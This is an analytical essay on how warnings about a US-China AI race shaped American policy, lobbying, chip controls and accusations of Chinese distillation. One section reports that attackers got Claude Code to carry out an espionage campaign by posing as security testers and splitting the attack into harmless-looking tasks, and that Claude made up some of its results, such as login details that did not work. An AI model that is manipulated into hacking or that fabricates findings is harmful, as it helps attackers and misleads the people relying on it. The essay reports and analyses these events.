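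Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wanted the government not to interfere with his company. In 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, he warned the Senate of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. He said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make Americans fall behind. Two years earlier, according to Transformer, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government.

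Others soon used the argument in the same way. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists it among the main arguments against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust bills and an AI accountability bill. None became law, but Congress seldom passes technology laws and the bills had other opponents. In *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025), ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, opposed breaking up or heavily regulating big technology companies. It argued that the United States could not match Beijing's subsidies and therefore needed to strengthen its own large firms to avoid losing to China.

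Companies that sell to the armed forces asked for more spending instead. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly 800 million dollars in 2021 to 1.8 billion in 2024. Over this period Palantir, a data company that made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to 10 billion dollars, and Scale AI received a deal worth 249 million. We can't tell from these sums what persuaded the Pentagon, which had also made the argument itself. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, warned of China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military.

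The National Security Commission on AI came closest to carrying a warning about China all the way to policy. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and many of its other members came from the industry. In its 2021 report, the commission said that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

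The commission probably influenced that decision, but partly because its people moved into government. Transformer cites WIRED reporting that traces the controls to a small group of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. The controls also closed off a large market to American chip companies, so they are a poor example of an industry getting whatever it wanted.

### Senate hearings, a California bill and another Manhattan Project

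In 2023 and 2024 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on AI oversight. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds that company representatives at the hearings linked the free development of AI to American values, and that several senators then took up the idea. One senator said that Beijing insisted on AI that reinforced the Communist Party's core values, and Chinese rules on generative AI do require something close to that. Senator Amy Klobuchar, however, spoke of an "American way of putting things in place" when arguing for regulation. The order in which they spoke fits the idea that the industry persuaded senators, but many senators had criticised China long before the hearings.

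The argument reached state politics in 2024, when California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged them to contact their representatives. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main objection was that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes. There is little sign that the argument about China influenced his decision.

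In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. Seven years earlier, Altman had said that China had such a project. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, also advised Palantir's chief executive. That role gave him an interest in military AI, but it does not show that the commission's fear of China was insincere.

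Claims about the size of the gap were changing quickly by then. The same month, Schmidt told an audience at Harvard that the United States was falling behind China, a shift from his earlier position, as The Harvard Crimson (2024) noted. Three months earlier, Werner had put China about a year behind on public benchmarks. Both claims were defensible because nobody had agreed on what to measure, but a legislator would have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

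### The 2025 Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order had required companies to share the results of safety tests on their most capable models with the government before release. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Given the timing, R1 could hardly have prompted the revocation, but Sacks used it afterwards as a justification.

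In March OpenAI sent the administration comments on the planned AI Action Plan. By Transformer's count, the comments mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. The company asked for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. The link to China is fairly direct for data centres, since computing power limits how capable a model can be. It is weaker for copyright, because looser rules would save the company money even if China had no AI industry. Google wrote in milder terms of a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy.

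The Plan, published in July, opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". It calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state regulation of AI, building infrastructure faster and buying more AI for the government, especially for the Pentagon. The industry had asked for much of this. Several officials responsible for AI policy had also come from the industry and may already have agreed with its requests. Sacks was a technology investor, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI.

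Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Plan came out. One Chinese participant told her group that the Plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it shows how the Plan could weaken the people in Beijing whom an American government worried about safety would most want to support.

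Warnings about China did not always persuade legislators. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, whose supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In August, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised over 100 million dollars to support candidates who favoured the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Companies would have had less reason to spend so much on elections if they could rely on warnings about China to persuade legislators.

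### The executive order of May 2026

The clearest recent example of a president using the argument concerns a fairly mild measure, a draft executive order asking companies to let the government test AI models before release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software weaknesses. Banks and officials worried about what such models could do, and the White House drafted the order. According to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, the draft would have set up voluntary testing over 90 days, with classified evaluations by the NSA. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) cites a New York Times report that companies would hand over their models between 14 and 90 days before release.

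Trump called off the signing on 21 May, a few hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). He also said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. He treated America's lead, rather than any claim that China was close behind, as a reason to avoid even voluntary tests. Advocates of such tests could equally have argued that the lead gave companies time for them.

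The delay has other possible explanations. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes people who said several chief executives could not attend. A second article in Fortune, published the next day, attributes the delay to lobbying by technology billionaires. All of these may have played a part. If lobbyists did persuade Trump, only the people in those conversations know whether they talked about China or their own release schedules.

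By 2 June Trump had signed a new version of the abandoned order, asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The government cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Worry about China may therefore have helped shorten the review from 90 days to 30, but it did not prevent a review.

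A former official told CyberScoop that the administration's early opposition to guardrails had left it without a good way to describe the tests it now wanted. This resembles Fearon's audience costs, except that the earlier position constrained the administration in domestic policy. Even so, by September Trump was using the China argument against Amodei's proposal to slow down. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident, partly because Congress was divided.

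### Chip controls and chip sales

A week before Trump postponed the order, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), its own account of the contest with China. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models, and those models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, the United States has left the loopholes open, and Chinese models are level with American ones or only a few months behind. China then spreads AI through its economy and armed forces faster than America does, and sells cheap AI to much of the world.

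Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, takes almost the opposite view of policy. It calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks has argued that Chinese AI running on American chips would be better than giving China a reason to build its own. He defines victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning its chips, software and models. Nvidia would earn more from freer sales, and Anthropic would face weaker competitors under tighter controls. But the two sides also disagree about how AI will develop:

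| | Anthropic | Supporters of chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| **Most important contest** | The most capable models | The most widely used technology |
| **Transformative AI** | Expected by 2028 | Several officials doubt AGI is near |
| **Effect of denying chips to China** | China falls further behind | China builds its own chips |
| **Policy** | Close loopholes in the controls | Sell more American technology abroad |

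The case for the controls depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives by 2028, a Chinese chip industry that matures in 2035 will come too late to affect who builds it first. If AI improves gradually for decades, losing the Chinese market could cost America more than a temporary lead is worth. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and anyone who agrees has much less reason to see the controls as urgent.

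The evidence on Chinese chips is easier to check. Anthropic cites a forecast, based on company plans, that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic also notes that Beijing began investing heavily in chips years before the controls. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Werner reports that China announced a 47.5 billion dollar fund for its chip industry in May 2024, after the controls, but that this was its third such fund in a decade. The controls may have made Beijing more determined, but they did not create its ambition. Anthropic has the stronger argument for the next year or two, because Chinese factories can't replace the missing chips that quickly.

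Anthropic also argues for a large American lead on safety grounds. It expects a close race to push companies into releasing models without careful testing and to make governments reluctant to regulate, and it thinks talks with China would go best if America were far ahead. The claim about close races agrees with the race models, but in those models rising enmity can cancel the benefit of a bigger lead, and the measures Anthropic wants would probably increase enmity. Werner worries that if China faced a gap it could never close, it might try to disrupt the supply of advanced chips or even move against Taiwan. Anthropic says that it respects the Chinese people and directs its warning at the Communist Party, but the party would have to agree to any talks.

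### Whether the race is a story the industry sold

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim (2026) make the most detailed criticism of this record in *When the Chips Are Down*. They argue that the technology industry has used the story of a race with China to obtain military contracts, export controls and weaker regulation, and that the story misrepresents what China is doing. One of the four presents much of their evidence in an article in Transformer. The evidence is mainly testimony, advertisements, lobbying documents and contracts, along with the careers of people who moved between companies and government.

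Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh put the point more strongly in earlier work that Rendall and colleagues quote, writing that the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies. He denies that both countries are trying to reach AGI first in order to dominate the world, but he does not deny that they compete in AI. Whether China is trying to reach AGI first for that purpose is a separate question about Chinese policy.

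There is good evidence that companies repeatedly used the argument about China and that they often stood to gain from what they asked for. The evidence that the argument caused the policies is much weaker. China's ambitions, its military growth and its disputes with the United States would have worried American officials even if no AI company had lobbied them, and no one can show what those officials would have decided without the lobbying.

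Some influential speakers also had no chips or models to sell. The research organisations RAND and CSET helped shape the Biden administration's thinking, and both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation had also given OpenAI $30 million and had close links with Anthropic. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is the same foundation, which now has a new name. The foundation has therefore funded both people who promoted the idea of a race and people who now criticise it, so funding is an unreliable guide to who is right.

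Many speakers also seem to believe the warning. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that members of Biden's senior staff returned to the subject of China in every background conversation and said they had calculated every move to keep it from winning in AI. People who raise a danger mainly to win over the public have less reason to dwell on it in private. The officials were still speaking to journalists, so the evidence is imperfect, but it fits sincere fear better than an attempt to persuade. It also suggests that the people promoting the idea of a race, whatever their motives, had a fully persuaded audience in these officials.

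Their fears have some basis. Anthropic describes how Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress ethnic minorities. It argues that powerful AI would end a dictatorship's dependence on human enforcers. It also says the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth 2.5 billion dollars to China. Even critics accept part of this. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, rejects the strategy built on these fears but calls the competition real and the risks genuine, and Werner believes AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage.

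Anthropic's evidence about carelessness is mixed but not trivial. An American government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This specific, testable charge supports concern about how Chinese companies release models, but it doesn't support dropping safety rules for American ones, which several of the campaigns wanted.

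### What lighter regulation would buy

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, and asks whether weakening regulation would improve it. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a country can keep the lead it gains, regulation significantly slows the country down, and the extra speed improves security by more than the missing safeguards harm it.

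He rejects all three assumptions. On the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a country might permanently give up its safeguards for an advantage that lasts less than a year. On the second, he argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and compares them to environmental standards, which he credits with helping to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. On the third, he expects weaker oversight to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term and biological weapons easier later. In the long run, he fears countries would deploy AGI they could not control. His title refers to the way both countries end up more exposed if each deregulates because it fears the other.

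The first argument is strong against deregulation alone, but Anthropic could agree with it and conclude that America should protect its lead with tighter chip controls. The percentages are also hard to interpret, because scores can converge when a test becomes too easy for the best models, even if one country's models remain better at harder work. The comparison with cars is the weakest because a car maker can spend years adapting to a new standard, while AI companies compete over releases a few weeks apart. Even a good rule might make them lose a lead they cared about.

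Abiri's third argument is that supporters of lighter rules usually describe the harm from China getting ahead and leave out the harm that an untested American model could do. This argument does not depend on how fast AI spreads or how much regulation costs. A month of extra testing might bring a Chinese competitor a month closer, but it might also prevent the kind of accident that OpenAI's agents caused in July 2026. A government has to estimate both effects to decide whether the month is worth it.

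### What the public makes of race messages

Most of the messages in this record targeted officials, but advertisements and election funds also try to influence voters. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early test of such messages in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, published in 2019. They randomly assigned people to read a nationalist message about staying ahead of China, a message about the dangers of an arms race, a message about common humanity, or no message. Participants then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made an arms race worse, and, separately, that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

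On average, people weakly agreed with both, and many saw no conflict between them. The nationalist message made little difference. Only the warning about an arms race had a clear effect, lowering support for military investment. Perhaps Americans in 2018 already took competition with China for granted, so hearing about it again added nothing, while the danger of racing was new to them. But participants read only one short text, and years of repetition by presidents and chief executives might have a different effect. The survey also came before ChatGPT, when few people had used a capable AI system.

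*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a newer study, covers more countries but addresses a different question. In its conjoint experiment, people in seven countries chose between packages of policies whose features varied at random, which shows how much each feature affected their choices. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones, whatever the AI was used for. Political ideology did not predict whether they supported regulation, though people who saw AI as a high risk supported it more.

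These preferences may help explain why campaigns for weaker rules talk about China so much, since putting innovation before safety is unpopular with voters. But the experiment did not test the effect of naming a rival, so it cannot show how many people would give up safety rules if they thought China would win otherwise.

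## Public accusations of copying and hacking

Most warnings about China concern what it might do with AI. Since 2025, American companies and agencies have also accused particular Chinese groups of past acts, such as using American models to break into computers or to train Chinese models. The accusers have usually published little of their evidence.

### Four steps to naming a state

Blaming a state for a hidden act takes four steps. Investigators first collect technical evidence, such as account records, network addresses and the operators' working hours. They then judge who the operators were, often by matching them to a known group. Next they judge whether a government directed the group, paid it or merely knew what it was doing. Finally, somebody decides whether to publish.

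Each step in attributing an attack adds doubt. If investigators are 90 per cent sure which group carried out an attack, and 80 per cent sure that this group works for a government, they should be only 72 per cent sure that the government was behind the attack. Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014) similarly describes attribution as reducing uncertainty, rather than as a technical problem that investigators either solve or don't.

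Egloff and Smeets (2021) study when a state should publicly name who carried out a cyber attack in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*. They argue that a government has to understand the attack, the attacker, the geopolitical situation, and its allies' views and actions. In their view, more public attribution is not always better. Naming the culprit can warn other targets, justify sanctions and make clear which behaviour the accuser will not accept. But it can also show attackers how investigators caught them, spoil negotiations and create pressure for a response that the government would rather not make. If the government then does nothing, it may suggest that such attacks carry no penalty.

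Companies with products to sell now make these accusations too. Florian Egloff has argued that public attributions by states and cybersecurity companies often lack transparency and are hard to verify, according to the University of Oxford. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends "reasonable transparency", which means explaining the reasons for an attribution while withholding some details.

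### Anthropic's report on Chinese hackers

In November 2025, Anthropic made the best-known accusation of hacking with AI. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes how the company caught a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations in several countries. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers got into a handful of them. They told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and they split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

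Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People still made the main decisions, such as when to move from exploring a network to breaking in. Claude made up some of its results, including login details that did not work.

The company attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group but gave no reasons in the report. It also published no indicators of compromise, which are digital traces, such as domain names and file fingerprints, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who complained that such reports normally include these traces and that little in this one was verifiable. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published such traces in its report on a suspected Chinese group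 that used language models. Anthropic did share technical indicators with partners, including other AI companies. It may have had good reasons to keep them from the attackers, but the public could not check its claims without them.

Anthropic gave its reasons a month later, when Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team, testified to Congress. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the company relied partly on the network the group used to hide its access to Claude. The group's targets also matched known targets of the Chinese Communist Party, and its operators observed Chinese working hours, lunch breaks and national holidays.

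The operators' working hours and holidays suggest that they were in China, but a criminal gang there might keep the same hours. China also had no public holiday in September 2025, so the holiday evidence presumably comes from before or after the weeks that Anthropic described. The choice of targets is better evidence of state involvement. However, outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's analysis, because it did not name the targets or describe the hidden network in enough detail to compare it with those of known groups.

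Other critics doubted that the AI had done so much. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, and Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, did not believe that attackers could get more out of the models than everyone else could. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. LeCun had a stake in the argument too, because Meta gave away its own models at the time. Anthropic also corrected its summary of the report a day after publishing it. Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second, rather than the thousands per second the company first reported.

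The doubts about what AI could do have held up less well than the doubts about the evidence. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 make it much easier to believe that a model could do most of the work in such a campaign, but they have no bearing on whether the operators of 2025 worked for the Chinese state. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

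American legislators treated the attribution as settled. Within two weeks, three Republican chairmen asked Anthropic and two other companies to testify. Their press release, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), wrongly described an attack "against the U.S. company". The group had used Anthropic's product to attack others, and Graham testified that nobody had broken into Anthropic. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* accepted the company's account but also overstated the threat to the United States. It referred to about 30 "US targets", whereas Graham's written testimony described the targets as foreign governments and global companies.

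Members of both parties then used the incident to support positions they already held. Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, attacked Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, and Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, complained about job losses at CISA. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said its purpose was not to slow innovation. Graham asked for government testing of models, more sharing of threat intelligence, and controls on chips.

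Chip controls would not have stopped this campaign, since the attackers were using an American model on American computers. Graham's argument was about later campaigns. He warned that with enough advanced chips, Chinese developers could train models better at hacking than American ones, and that attacks from those models would be much harder to detect.

### From DeepSeek to the September advisory

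OpenAI made the first accusations of distillation in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek's app became the most popular free app on the iPhone. The company said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its models. DeepSeek was one of the companies OpenAI investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

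In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had tried to distil their models. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese laboratories and Claude, through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, while Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries. By September Anthropic's count was nearly 200 million. Both totals come from Anthropic, which made the accusation, and because they may cover different companies and periods, they don't reliably show how fast the copying grew.

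The White House made the same accusation in April, in the memo by Michael Kratsios. The memo named no companies, according to Particle.news' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distillation to Copy U.S. AI Models*. The administration planned to share information with American developers and look for ways to hold the copiers accountable. An analyst quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* said that such beliefs were increasingly shaping American policy, "whether fully substantiated or not".

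The 8 September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), was much more specific. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, since at least late 2024. They listed which American models several of the companies had used and for what purpose. For example, Moonshot AI had allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

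This account depends mostly on the agencies' word. The part about DeepSeek has a single footnote, to the company's own technical report. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used 12 listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But OpenAI released one of the 12, GPT-5, in August 2025, about seven months after R1 came out, and Anthropic released another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at the end of that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, and a wrong date would not make the whole charge false. Still, readers who cannot see the records have little except such details to judge it by.

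The judgement that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" is weaker than it may sound, because a government can be aware of something without ordering it. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* offers some public evidence of awareness. It carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. Many described using American models to produce training material, and some were by researchers at Alibaba and leading universities. Official policy encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for factories but does not direct companies to copy American models. Chinese officials could therefore hardly have missed the practice, though they may not have known about the fraudulent accounts.

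The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is a poor measure of importance. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens from American models would be less than a tenth of one per cent of its training data. Yet a small amount of good data can matter a lot late in training. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University needed only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build a set of 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. The agencies would have to show how much worse the Chinese models would be without distillation to support their claim.

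They also challenged the $5.6 million training cost that had made DeepSeek famous, calling it misleading because it left out "the true cost of the data" from distillation. They gave no estimate of that cost. DeepSeek's report had already said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

The data could have been cheap to buy. Output from a strong American model commonly cost 15 dollars per million tokens in 2025, so ten billion tokens would have cost 150,000 dollars, less than 3 per cent of DeepSeek's figure. The objection makes more sense if the true cost means what American companies spent building the models that gave the answers. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers the objection the sharpest line in the advisory, because the low figure had convinced investors that a leading model could be cheap to build.

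### The Commerce Ministry's reply

China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day by both denying the conduct and excusing it. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called the accusations groundless but also defended distillation as common practice. It added that some American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models.

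The agencies had already accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, and complained instead about disguised access and broken terms of use. The ministry responded by criticizing the terms, accusing American companies of abusing their market position by imposing overly broad geographic restrictions, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. It also objected to security agencies issuing the statement, saying this tied the interests of individual companies to national security. This objection has some merit, because the agencies described the harm partly as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", and a few companies would be the first to suffer from that.

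Distillation is not illegal, as The Straits Times notes, although OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing ones. Chinese companies are not the only ones to ignore such terms. According to an OpenAI announcement cited by Engadget, Elon Musk admitted to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company, xAI. OpenAI had reason to publicise this, since Musk was suing it, but he made the admission under cross-examination.

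Chinese officials had been less combative in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they told American officials that they were open to acting if the copying amounted to intellectual property theft, though they made no firm commitments. Some Chinese developers have since asked their regulator what separates ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection, which suggests they thought the accusations might have consequences.

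### Threats, safeguards and a chip rule

For most of 2026 the American government was more willing to make accusations than to punish. Kratsios' memo came out a month before Trump travelled to Beijing. In June, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported that the White House had held off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List to avoid raising tensions with China. Americans need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on that list. On 23 July Bessent wrote that sanctions and new listings would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft.

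The Commerce Ministry complained in September that the executive and Congress had repeatedly threatened sanctions that year. But by mid-October the US government had put no Chinese company on the list for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes a narrower response that included bans on government purchases of Chinese models and support for American models that anyone can download.

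Companies moved faster, and Anthropic changed how Claude handles conversations to make its reasoning harder to extract. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports that the agencies also advised developers to give suspected copiers altered answers, or switch them to a weaker model, without telling them. This could interfere with safety research, because someone testing a model for dangerous behaviour might unknowingly be testing a different one. The agencies recommended telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about these changes, but a developer can only tell the researchers it knows about.

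The most serious measure so far is a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for many overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. In guidance published on 1 December, the department gave some operators that already provide such services until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule closes a gap in the chip controls that began in 2022, so Washington might well have introduced it without complaints about distillation.

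People familiar with two of the accused companies say that chip restrictions and safeguards against distillation are slowing both companies down. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of better safeguards. The chip rule could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot's major releases could go from six months apart to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The safeguards have slowed Moonshot too, and it has reportedly begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. These claims all come from anonymous sources. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its design.

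Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told VOA that the safeguards and the chip rule affect different stages of model development. A developer first gives a model its basic abilities through pretraining, a long and expensive run that needs a great deal of computing power. It then improves the model at particular tasks in post-training, where answers from a better model are most useful. Chan therefore expects the safeguards to soon delay updates to existing models, and the chip rule to have a major effect on the next flagship models.

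### Whether copying makes a rival look strong or weak

An accusation of copying can make a rival look weak, because a company that needs its competitor's answers is presumably behind. Bessent drew this conclusion when he said China could never get ahead. Kratsios had written in April that the copies could not match the full abilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A security researcher known as the Grugq responded to Anthropic's espionage report by asking why Chinese hackers had to use Anthropic if China was doing so well.

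Others use the same charge to make the rival look dangerous. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, warned that distillation threatened "to close the gap" with American companies. An American official who knew about the talks in Chengdu told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. On this view, American developers cannot solve this problem by working faster, because each new model gives their rivals something better to copy.

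Both descriptions could be right if copying lets a follower stay close but never pass. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader cuts safety because the follower might overtake it, so a follower that could only copy would leave the leader time for testing, even if the gap was small. But an accusation of theft may also increase enmity, and Chinese developers may depend on copying less than the agencies think. Two people familiar with the developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

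The safeguards partly test whether distillation is the core of Chinese development. If it is, blocking it should leave Chinese models further behind within a release or two. The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot fit this prediction, but Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November and claims that it performs as well as models about three or four times its size. Moonshot isn't a clear test either, because it has found other models to copy. The chip rule took effect while the safeguards were still improving, so it will be hard to tell which caused any slowdown in 2027.

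## How China has answered

If American accusations push China into a race, China would have behaved differently without them. Nobody can observe what it would have done, but Chinese policy can be compared before and after race talk became common in Washington. Other evidence comes from Chinese officials' replies to particular speeches and essays, and from a few reports about people and companies inside China.

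China clearly competes with the United States in developing, selling and using AI. It is much less clear that the Chinese government is trying to build AGI first to gain lasting power over other countries, which is the race that critics of race talk fear most.

### Chinese plans from 2017 to 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its plan to become a world leader in AI in July 2017. Observers often trace the plan to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's laboratory DeepMind that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. Reports that the Obama administration published in October 2016 on preparing for AI and funding research may also have influenced the plan. The dates fit both explanations but don't show how much either mattered. Neither the matches nor the reports accused China of anything, so China had its ambition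 before Americans began warning about it.

The alarm then started on the American side. According to Transformer, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that presented the contest as at least as important as the space race. If this was the beginning of a spiral, it started with a Chinese plan for an industry, which Americans then treated as a threat.

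China's most comprehensive AI strategy is now the AI+ initiative, which contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence. It resembles the 2015 Internet+ programme and is meant to spread AI through many industries, strengthen the economy and help with the country's demographic problems. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

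China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The promise is cautious, and the Chinese term may be weaker than the English one because it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Transformer that the AI+ plan was very much in line with how Chinese leaders had imagined the technology six years earlier. In those six years, the US government restricted chip sales, companies lobbied Congress about the Chinese threat, and an American president declared a race for global dominance. If Sheehan is right, these actions did little to change the Chinese government's basic aims. His judgement is the best evidence against the idea that race talk has already turned China towards AGI, although he can only judge what the government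 makes public.

The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a large state project to build AGI would need. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has the level of secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Outsiders would probably notice the buildings, electricity use and staff of a very large project, but they might miss a smaller secret programme.

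### Ambition and scarcity

Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI. But Zhipu raised only about $2 billion from its funding rounds and initial public offering, less than a sixth of what Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of Brookings says Chinese developers are racing in other ways, by making AI cheaper to run, getting more people to use it and building it into physical products.

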